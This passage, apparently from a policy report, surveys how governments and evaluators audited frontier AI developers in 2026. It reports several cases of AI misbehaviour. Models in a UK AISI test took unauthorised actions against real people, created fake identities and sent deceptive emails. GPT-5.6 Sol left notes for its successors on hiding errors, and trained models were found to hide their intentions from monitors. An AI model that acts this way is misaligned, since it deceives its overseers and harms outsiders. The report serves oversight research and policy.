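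Existing policies leave gaps. Brundage and colleagues compared the policies of seven companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, with four categories of risk. As a group, the policies fully covered information security but only partly covered deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. A reviewer who checked only whether a company followed its policy would have no reason to report what the policy left out.

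Public minimum standards would stop a company from passing an audit with an empty promise, and they could still leave some decisions to the company. Dutch law, for example, requires a minimum number of classroom hours but lets a school's founders choose its beliefs. A government could similarly require developers to check whether large training runs reward deception, but let them choose the method. Developers could no longer ignore that risk, but they would still control most of their research agenda.

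A numerical limit would be harder to justify. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people could lose control of AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative beyond the test's specific settings. If a government wrote an unreliable test into law, it could force developers to change useful models and still miss dangerous ones. Companies might also do no more than the minimum. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless consider meaningful standards, with strong incentives to comply, essential to auditing. The poor record of the chemical industry's unenforced Responsible Care codes supports their view.

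Another remedy is to make every developer answer the same questions in public. The company with the vague promise would have to state how many training runs it had checked, and readers could compare its answer with its rival's. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations* (2025) compared the published reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in this way for chemical and biological risks. Its framework covered how developers describe their tests, not how safe the models are.

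Publishing the answers takes almost no decisions away from the developer, but it works only if someone with influence reads them and cares. A hospital choosing between two models might, but Hugging Face had no such choice before the attack. Comparisons can also make an honest developer look worse, because a developer that looks hard for deception will probably find more of it than one that barely looks. Readers would need to see how much each company checked as well as what it found.

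A duty to explain would let a developer depart from a published norm if it said why. British listed companies have worked under a similar rule on corporate governance since the 1990s. The rule leaves the decision with the company, which suits AI development, where the recommended method may be outdated within months. But a company can satisfy the rule with a few standard sentences, and many British companies have done so. An auditor could help by checking whether the facts in the explanation are true, without deciding whether the reason is good enough.

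The duty to explain departures from a developer's own policy should also apply when the developer weakens that policy. Otherwise the developer could delete a promise before the audit and have nothing to explain. A company that had never promised anything would still have nothing to explain, unless the duty also covered departures from a norm written by someone else.

The three remedies therefore work better together. A narrow legal minimum could cover dangers to outsiders, who cannot protect themselves by choosing a different developer. Beyond that minimum, every company would answer common questions and explain any departures from recommended practice. The company that merely considered deception once a year would have to publish and defend that fact, and might fall below the legal minimum. It would still choose its leaders, its mission and most of its methods.

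### Michael Power's objection

Even well-chosen standards can change a company in unintended ways. In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power examined the rapid spread of auditing through British public life in the 1980s and 1990s. He argued that auditors often check an organisation's system of controls instead of the work itself, because paperwork is easier to verify. Organisations then change how they work to produce what auditors can check.

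Power described two ways an audit can go wrong. An organisation may set up a separate office to satisfy its auditors while everyone else carries on as before, so the audit reassures outsiders without improving anything. Or the audit may change the work too much. When assessors began grading research at British universities, for example, editing books and reviewing colleagues' papers counted for little, although scholarship depends on both.

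Similar problems could arise at an AI developer, where an auditor might reward complete documents and overlook a researcher's well-founded worry because nobody knows how to measure it. Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* acknowledges that audits may create false confidence and that developers may overfit to them, learning to pass the audit without becoming safer. *Audit Cards* (2025) adds that companies have strong incentives to game audits and to influence how auditors report the results.

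Auditors can examine the work itself, which is the best answer to Power's objection. Bank examiners read loan files as well as policies, and closely supervised banks have a lower share of bad loans, which is hard to explain by better paperwork alone. At an AI developer, auditors could read the model's attempts at its training tasks. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures, change the scope when they find a problem, and run tests that the developer cannot observe.

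Some changes that make a developer easier to audit also help the developer. A developer that keeps complete training records for an auditor can use them to find its own mistakes.

This answer is weaker when the model being audited can learn from the check. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that penalising a model for bad intentions in its written reasoning could teach it to hide those intentions and keep misbehaving. A developer that trained its models to produce clean reasoning for an auditor could therefore make Apollo's fourth claim false while appearing to support it. The auditor would need to check whether training had ever rewarded or penalised the model's written reasoning, and the developer would have to give up using such training to make its models look safe.

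## Which inspections and audits do governments now require or request?

An outside auditor can examine a developer's training records only if the developer agrees or the law requires it. Governments asked for many more outside checks in 2026, but most still depend on the developer's agreement. British and American institutes test models that developers choose to submit. The White House has collected voluntary promises, and California regulates auditors without requiring any developer to hire one. Illinois and the European Union, however, have passed binding rules.

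### Government testers who depend on consent

Britain set up its institute for testing frontier models, now called UK AISI, in 2023. In 2025 the institute reported funding of £66 million a year. No British law requires developers to submit their models, so UK AISI negotiates access with each company. It does not act as a regulator or certify models as safe, and it leaves release decisions to the developers.

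UK AISI can publish embarrassing findings about named models. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that when UK AISI tested the hacking abilities of two models in July, they took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. The models invented identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. UK AISI had given them internet access and switched off key safeguards, and its researchers did not fully understand why the models had turned to real targets. It is now building network controls and live monitoring. A public inspector's tests can therefore endanger outsiders in the same way as a developer's own, and Hugging Face would have been no safer if a government had run the test that led to the attack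 on it.

The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small office in the Commerce Department. OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed to let it test their models in August 2024. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI later renegotiated those agreements to match the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 it announced similar agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI.

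Under these agreements, CAISI tests models before and after release, sometimes in classified facilities. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model could do for someone who bypassed them. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, including some of unreleased models.

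CAISI does this work on very little money. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Anthropic took in that much about every two hours in the first nine months of 2026. Even if CAISI had spent all three years' budgets on its first 40 evaluations, each would have received only about $750,000, slightly more than the estimated cost of an audit at AAL-1, the lowest assurance level.

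The administration has asked Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027 (Gates and Szakal, 2026, *NIST Budget Update*). A House bill, H.R. 9363, would give CAISI a permanent basis in law and $20 million a year, though its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks the office needs close to $100 million. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Obernolte that qualified testers are hard to recruit because private companies pay them more.

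CAISI's independence is also in doubt. Its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press story published by PBS News, *AP sources* (2026). ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), adds that CAISI had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. By then CAISI had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump had told agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence".

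The reporting line matters because the White House has other interests in these companies. The administration banned Anthropic from federal agencies and has discussed taking a public stake in OpenAI. If officials with those interests could influence CAISI's findings, a developer would have reason to worry about how they might use its test results. Without published research, outsiders are also unlikely to notice if someone softens a finding.

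CAISI still publishes some guidance. In October it joined the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents slip out of control. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes them. The agencies recommend that developers assume agents will often find and exploit weak points, be able to shut agents down quickly, and use independent external auditors. They also recommend that developers assess the risks before each training run or test and go ahead only once their own leaders are satisfied, which leaves the decision to start with the company.

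### The order of June 2026

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an order creating a voluntary system for the government to examine powerful models before release. He had abruptly postponed a nearly identical draft in late May (Lennett, 2026, *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*). The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), covers models with advanced hacking abilities. After consulting other officials, the NSA's director uses a classified set of tests to decide which models are dangerous enough to count as "covered frontier models".

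A developer may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The developer and the government jointly choose these partners, such as hospitals and power grid operators, which get early access so they can fix weaknesses in their software. The 30 days come before this early release, so the public may have to wait longer than a month.

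The May draft allowed the government 90 days for the review, while some people in the industry wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Under its own terms, the final order cannot be used to create a compulsory licence or any other form of advance permission for new models.

Officials worked out the details over the next two months and presented them to the leading developers at the White House on 4 August, but did not publish them. Nolan learned some of them from people familiar with the meeting and other news reports. The system covers closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, if they are state of the art and pose a risk to national security. A person familiar with the briefing told her that officials had defined neither term clearly. Companies should submit models that are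 nearly ready to launch, and officials from several agencies will review them.

Under one reported condition, the model would stay in a secure environment during the review, and the company's own employees would have limited access to it. This could hurt developers more than the delay, because they use unreleased models for their own research, and a month of limited access to one could slow work on the next. But the condition would also address the danger from models in internal use, which many proposals overlook. For example, an unreleased OpenAI model was involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

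The system appears not to cover open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Smaller companies that make these models fear that customers will prefer a closed model the government has reviewed. The gap also makes the system less effective for security, because officials worry most about open-weight models from Chinese companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

### Did the government delay GPT-5.6?

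In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), published on 26 June, OpenAI said it was starting with a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners at the US government's request. It expected to release the models more widely in the following weeks. The June order was then less than four weeks old, and the system it called for did not yet exist.

It is less certain who chose the first customers. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. But Sam Altman reportedly told staff in a memo that the government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to IBTimes UK's *GPT-5.6 Rollout Delayed*. He seemed to suggest the same publicly. The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6 as US seeks early access* reports that he wrote on X that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea but that he disliked "the government picking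 the customers". Bloomberg put the number of partners at 20, according to The Stack's *OpenAI releases our strongest model yet*.

OpenAI objected to making the arrangement permanent. It argued that government control over access keeps the best tools from people who need them, including those who defend computer systems. It said it had agreed this time because the limited preview was the strongest path to a broader release.

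The request was voluntary, but OpenAI had just seen the government use a compulsory power against Anthropic. On 12 June the government had imposed an export control order requiring Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic disabled both models for all users, according to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*. Two weeks later, on the day OpenAI announced its limited preview, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations.

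OpenAI's statement does not show that it agreed because it feared similar treatment. But a developer has reason to treat a request from officials who can restrict its exports much as a bank treats a request from an examiner. Control over who the customers are also comes closer to a developer's core identity than control over the release date, because the developer's limits on use include decisions about whom it will serve.

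### What six companies promised at the White House

On 29 September, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of checks that companies training and deploying frontier models should have:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical threats. The controls should also keep models from breaking into other systems.
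2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The accord has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding". No agency supervises it, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty under its terms. The signatories agreed only that it might make sense to turn the steps into law "over time".

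The accord also omits most of what would make an outside audit credible. According to National Law Review, it has no qualifications for auditors, no test of their independence and no duty to publish their findings. Kumari writes in *US AI accord* that there is also no common auditor or agreed testing method. Each company can hire its own auditor and decide how much to show the auditor.

This arrangement takes few decisions away from a developer. The company must have a board committee, but it fills the committee with its own directors and need not give them power to stop a release. OpenAI's foundation already has a safety committee with that power.

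On 3 December the administration and the companies met again and agreed on dates, according to a White House statement reported by Reuters. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and each "will aim" to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

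These dates could cause trouble because a company may hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to apply. An early audit might have to start from the company's existing policies, however vague. The companies could avoid this by asking their auditors to comment on the draft standards before adopting them, but an auditor who helps write a standard may later be reluctant to criticise it.

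Setting common standards also carries a legal risk. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set them, and competitors that agree on how to run their businesses can break antitrust law. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that plaintiffs have already sued developers over an alleged agreement to slow AI development.

### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce the promises?

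The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) may have a role even though the accord doesn't give it one. The FTC enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices. A company can violate that ban by misleading customers about something it wasn't required to do, and the FTC has often brought such cases over privacy policies. It resolved at least 50 cases about data privacy or cybersecurity between 2010 and 2020, according to Mondaq's *New Executive AI Order Mandates Minimally Burdensome Approach By States*.

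Suppose a developer tells business customers that an independent auditor has checked its controls, when the auditor saw only a slide presentation. The FTC could argue that the developer had deceived the customers about something that affected their choice of model. The accord would not need to be binding, because the case would be about the false statement.

The accord's own wording would be harder to enforce. "Robust" controls can mean almost anything, and a company that says it will aim to hold a meeting has not clearly lied if the meeting happens late. The FTC would also have to show that the promise mattered to customers, many of whom may never have heard of it. The FTC is therefore more likely to win a case over a specific claim about an audit than one over a failure to carry out the accord.

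It is unclear whether the agency would bring such a case. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of four officials leading the Super Intelligence Force, which Trump created in October to coordinate federal policy on AI. Another is Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon. Leading the force should keep Ferguson well informed about what the companies have promised. It also gives him a stake in the success of a policy that depends on their cooperation, which could make him slower to accuse one of them.

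### California regulates the auditors

California started by legislating on AI auditors, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1405 and SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, argued that the public cannot expect the industry to "grade its own homework", according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Neither law imposes a general duty on developers to have an audit, as a law-firm summary in Mondaq explains, although the CBS headline suggests otherwise.

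AB 1405 sets rules for anyone who sells or conducts a covered audit, which assesses the internal controls a company needs to comply with state AI law. From 1 January 2029, these auditors must be registered with a state agency. A test unrelated to state law, such as a private check on whether a model deceives its users, might fall outside the rule.

Registered auditors must meet several tests of independence:

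- They may not audit a company if a financial, business, employment or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity.
- They may not evaluate their own earlier work.
- They may not assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, had significant responsibility at the company for the subject of the audit.

The waiting period resembles the one for senior bank examiners, but it applies to people moving from industry to auditing rather than the reverse. It would stop an engineer from leaving a developer in June and auditing her own project in September. It would no longer stop her 15 months after leaving, but the broader rule on conflicting interests could still exclude her if she would be judging choices she had made herself.

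An auditor's report must describe the audit's scope, results and limitations, whether the company followed its internal safety standards, and how the company should fix any deficiencies. Auditors must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. The state can investigate an auditor who breaks the rules, remove it from the register and refer the case to the attorney general. These penalties apply to the auditor and do not affect the developer's right to release its models.

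SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for auditors, who can become independent verification organizations (IVOs) if they show enough expertise in assessing AI risks. Each IVO must report annually to the state agency and the legislature on its methods, its governance and any funding that bears on its independence. To avoid duplicate work, the agency must let reports prepared for similar audits count towards the law's requirements where they cover the same matters.

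The main incentive for developers to have an audit under SB 813 is protection in court. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, having had the audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A developer could use a thorough audit as evidence that it had acted carefully, but the same report could hurt the developer if managers had ignored the auditor's warning of the danger. Judges have not yet interpreted the phrase, so nobody knows how much protection an audit would give.

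Newsom soon wanted to go further. On 18 September he signed Executive Order N-9-26, which brought forward some of the deadlines by about a year. The state must publish the criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and open its register of auditors the same year. The order also told the agency to consult national experts and submit recommendations by 16 November 2026 on four ideas:

- placing IVOs on the premises of frontier developers;
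- having IVOs verify developers' safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments;
- creating a "kill switch" for frontier models that the government has verified;
- requiring developers to report incidents in which they lose control of a model.

An IVO working inside a developer would see far more than one that visited once a year. Whether it could publish what it saw would depend on its contract, as with the evaluators developers already admit. If the state only checked that the kill switch worked, the developer would still decide whether to shut down a model. If the state could also order a shutdown, California would have more power over developers than the NRC's inspectors have over reactors, since the inspectors need their agency to close one. The governor's order only asked for advice on these ideas.

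### Compulsory checks in Illinois and Europe

Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits from 2028, a requirement California left out. Crowell & Moring survey recent state laws on frontier AI and single out only SB 315 for requiring safety audits.

Illinois's audit rule could have effects well beyond the state, because a developer normally trains a model once and sells it everywhere. An auditor checking a developer's safety practices for Illinois would examine the same staff and training runs that serve customers in Texas or Japan. But the law's value will depend heavily on what auditors check, and the first results are more than a year away.

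The European Union has the strongest powers over developers' models. Its AI Act sets extra duties for providers of general-purpose models that could pose systemic risks, meaning serious harm on a large scale. The law presumes this of any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Providers must test these models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties apply to American companies that offer their models in the EU.

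Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for providers of general-purpose AI models. Under Article 91 it can demand documents and information. If these are not enough to judge whether a provider complies, the Commission can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, for example after a warning from its scientific panel. The evaluators can request access to the model, including its source code, through the interface customers use or by other technical means.

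Article 93 contains the power most likely to override a company's decision. The Commission can tell a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For scale, 3% of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 would be about $1 billion.

A provider does not need a licence or other approval from the Commission before it releases a general-purpose model, and the Commission usually has to gather information before it can act. The Commission could restrict a dangerous model but could not choose the developer's next project, leaders or charter. If it ordered a company to withdraw a model from Europe, the company could still sell the model elsewhere.

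Most large developers plan to show compliance by following the EU's code of practice, which is voluntary to sign. Meta refused in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks, in addition to their own tests. They may skip the independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they search early enough but find no qualified evaluators.

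The second exception could matter a great deal while few organisations can do outside evaluations. A developer that found no available evaluator might still meet the code, although it would have to allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment. Signatories send full reports on their models to the Commission but publish summaries only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks, so outsiders may learn much less than the regulator does.

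### The unfinished federal bill

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) is the main attempt to make outside checks compulsory across the United States. It began as a bipartisan bill by House members Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte. It would set requirements for internal risk management, corporate governance and independent evaluation, which would give legal force to much of what the six companies promised in September. Trahan wants frontier AI overseen by a civilian agency whose decisions the public can question, rather than by the national security agencies that run the voluntary reviews.

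By 1 December the bill had not become law. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting it and might go ahead without fellow sponsor Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. The new version would add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors with little human involvement. Outsiders would then examine part of a developer's research agenda.

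Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the prospects for stricter rules. But pending bills expire when the new Congress meets in January, so the FRONTIER Act and the bill to put CAISI into law would have to start again. Trump could veto either bill, and the Democrats' 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate fall short of the two-thirds needed to override a veto.

### How the regimes compare

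| Regime | Binding? | Who inspects | What they see | What the public sees | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | No | Government institute | Models, some with safeguards off | Selected findings | Developer |
| CAISI agreements | No | Government office | Models before and after release, often with weaker safeguards | No research by November 2026 | Developer |
| June 2026 order | No | Officials from several agencies | Closed models close to launch | The order, but not the detailed framework | Developer |
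| White House Accord | No | Auditor the company hires | Controls, monitoring and detection | No duty to publish audits | Developer |
| California and Illinois | Audits optional in California, compulsory in Illinois from 2028 | Private auditors | In California, controls needed to comply with state law | In California, a register of auditors | In California, the developer |
| EU AI Act | Yes | European Commission or its experts | Documents, models and source code | Some summaries from signatories of the code | Commission can restrict or withdraw a model |

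The last column covers only each regime's own rules. The US government also has powers outside these programmes, and used one in June when it issued an export control order that affected Anthropic. A developer that considers only the voluntary review would underestimate what the government can do to a release it dislikes.

### Too many rules, or too few with force?

Developers object that separate rules in each state and country multiply the work without making anyone safer. A company could face an annual audit for Illinois, an auditor with different credentials for California, an evaluation for the EU and another auditor under the White House Accord. Each might require the same training records in a different form, and every additional team with access adds to the risk of leaks.

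The Trump administration has made a similar case against state laws. In December 2025 the president ordered a task force to challenge these laws in court and allowed agencies to withhold some federal funding from states whose AI laws conflict with his policy. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed another route in *A blueprint for a federal framework*. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, describes its main idea as "reverse federalism", in which Congress would write existing and pending state laws into a single national framework.

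This objection applies more to future costs than to present ones. Illinois will not require an audit until 2028, California does not require one, and SB 813 lets companies reuse some of their earlier work. The largest developers can afford several audits, but a company with a few dozen staff could struggle, so shared evidence standards would help it more than they would help OpenAI. The revised FRONTIER Act might not satisfy the industry, because it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules, so states could still ask for more.

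Critics of the voluntary approach worry that developers still police themselves. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI rest entirely on tests by the companies or by assessors they selected. CAISI and UK AISI are exceptions, since neither works for the companies, but both need a developer's consent to test an unreleased model. The accord adds an auditor but doesn't change who picks and pays it, a problem other proposals try to solve.

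Opposite sides of the regulation debate have criticised the secrecy of the June framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which wants enforceable rules, complained that a rulebook known only to the companies cannot protect the public. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours lighter regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". Both criticisms have merit, because outsiders cannot check whether a company has followed an unpublished framework, and a small developer cannot tell whether officials treated its model the same way as a larger rival's.

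A voluntary scheme can also leave a developer less free than a binding one with clear limits. The Commission must act under a published law, and a company can challenge its decision in the EU's courts. When American officials asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6, they did not publish the standard they were applying, and OpenAI had no formal decision to appeal. OpenAI could have refused, but the same government had taken Anthropic's best models off the market two weeks earlier.

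## What may evaluators inside AI companies see and publish?

In September 2026, while governments were asking to test models, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their offices. An embedded evaluator can examine how a company trains and uses its models, as well as how the finished models behave. The company agrees to this by contract, so it can negotiate what the evaluators see, whom they question and what they may publish.

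### Why evaluators asked to come inside

Developers used to call in outside evaluators mainly in the weeks before a launch. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) described such assessments as a way to confirm or add evidence to the company's safety claims and to protect against blind spots.

METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows the limits of this approach. OpenAI supplied two versions of the model, its raw reasoning, a setup guide and answers to a questionnaire. Of these, only the answers could show METR what the model had done during training. METR (2026) disclosed at the top of its post that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the results before publication.

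OpenAI later published a finding that the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had begun during training to leave instructions advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. An evaluator who sees only the finished model could easily miss such behaviour during training.

TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* cites John Steidley of Palisade Research, another AI safety group, on a narrower use of training records. He said an evaluator needs them to find out whether a developer trained a model specifically to do well on a test of resistance to being shut down.

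A developer's own staff also use models before any customer does. METR argued in January 2025 that models can be dangerous before release, so testing them just before launch is not enough. The attack on Hugging Face supported that argument because it involved an unreleased model. TecnoAndroid reports that many researchers, including Apollo's, think outside observers working permanently at OpenAI could have prevented the attack. They may be right, but OpenAI's own staff took days to notice it, and a few evaluators might have been examining something else at the time.

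Both companies had already tried short visits. A METR employee spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring of its AI agents, and METR published the results in March 2026. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to do similar work at OpenAI. They could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they had escorts on site and had to use OpenAI's devices, which never left the premises.

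The evaluators found several weaknesses at OpenAI and described them in a 61-page report for the company, but the public received only a broad summary. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* adds that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently reveal the redactions, so readers of the summary could not tell how much had been removed. OpenAI said it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

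### The pledges of 12 September

Dario Amodei made the first pledge in an essay calling for the industry to slow AI progress. He wanted every frontier developer to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether the company kept to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei committed Anthropic to this without waiting for its competitors, in a passage quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026). Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment.

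The companies and the evaluators then had to agree on what the evaluators could publish. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over publication because they feared losing trade secrets, although Anthropic had recently become more open in the talks. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* explains the main difficulty, which is that judging a model's risks may require information the company considers crucial intellectual property.

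Evaluators can also lose secrets to attackers. In August METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and later probed its public systems. METR believed the attackers had not reached any sensitive information, but an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target.

On 14 October METR proposed its own terms, including private interviews with staff, timely publication, and disclosure of any redactions or limits on access. It also wanted evaluators of unreleased models to have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have" (quoted in Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026).

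### What METR can do at Anthropic

Anthropic announced its arrangement the next day in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams. The company said its staff could share information with them as they would with a colleague who worked on alignment risk, the risk that models pursue aims their developers did not intend.

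The METR team cannot see customers' data, legally privileged information or details of the models' internal architecture. Because evaluators may also work for other companies, Anthropic worries that details of the architecture could leak. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that the company says it will generally try to share them, after an internal review, when a question requires it. The team also must not share what it learns with the rest of METR, including colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

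METR can publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. The company can still require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance. According to the announcement, as translated in Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), METR can also describe the redactions publicly and say whether it considers them justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

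Suppose METR concluded that a change in training had made a model more deceptive, and Anthropic removed the description of the change. METR could still publish the conclusion, tell readers that important evidence was missing, and object to the removal. Readers would learn that the two disagreed, but they wouldn't learn enough to decide who was right.

Other evaluators get less freedom under a system of three tiers:

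- In the first tier, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge in public.
- The third adds employee-like access, with publication rights similar to those of the second.

METR was the only evaluator in the third tier in October. Anthropic was also working with the consultancy Accenture and had begun talks with Hugging Face. SecureBio, a biological security nonprofit, was in the first tier and was reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review. An evaluator in the first tier therefore needs Anthropic's approval for its current report and for promotion to a higher tier, which could discourage harsh criticism.

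### What readers could check in METR's November reports

On 5 November, METR published the results of a longer stay at Anthropic in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how quickly Anthropic was improving its models and how much AI was helping. The work began on 12 August, a month before Amodei's pledge, and ended on 29 October. It took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff and included about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

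METR estimated that progress on well-defined tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025, but said the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. Internal access improved the estimate by letting METR include data on unreleased models, which made its figure higher than the 1.7 times speed-up Anthropic had reported with an earlier model. METR also saw informal polls in which Anthropic employees estimated that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. It treated these answers as very weak evidence because staff had put little effort into them, and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount.

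Readers could check much less of this reasoning than METR could. METR was free to share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR listed important evidence that it could and could not discuss, and said some redactions were hard to describe without revealing secrets. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that the public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than would be ideal. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the redacted evidence.

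Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he defended them by saying the details were commercially sensitive and could give others a "roadmap" for going faster. Withholding such a roadmap could serve the public, since faster progress everywhere could increase the risks METR was studying. But it would also help Anthropic against its competitors, and outsiders cannot tell which reason led to a particular redaction.

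McCandlish described this assessment as separate from the embedded evaluators Anthropic had promised. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from it, while the October terms allowed redactions only in narrow categories. Under those terms, the report might have kept more evidence, depending on the exact categories. Anthropic has named computing and training information as examples of what it considers commercially sensitive.

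In a second report published that day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. However, METR disagreed with the company about its early-warning threshold, which METR thought the models had plausibly already crossed. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from this report too, but readers still learned of the disagreement.

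In October 2025, METR compared full and redacted drafts of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It concluded that, on balance, Anthropic's publicly stated reasons justified the redactions (METR, 2025). Such a judgement is useful because only someone who has read both versions can make it.

### What OpenAI agreed to in November

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which study the behaviour or inner workings of AI models. In the announcement, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI said assessors would get some of the internal resources its own researchers have, depending on what each assessment needed. These could include training data, source code, copies of models saved during training, monitoring systems and conversations with the staff responsible.

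Apollo's assessment has the most detailed public terms. It covers the four claims about subversion described earlier, and only for agreed models and periods. OpenAI can withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, creates a security risk or threatens its intellectual property. UA.News reports that OpenAI agreed not to hide data merely because they might be unfavourable to the company.

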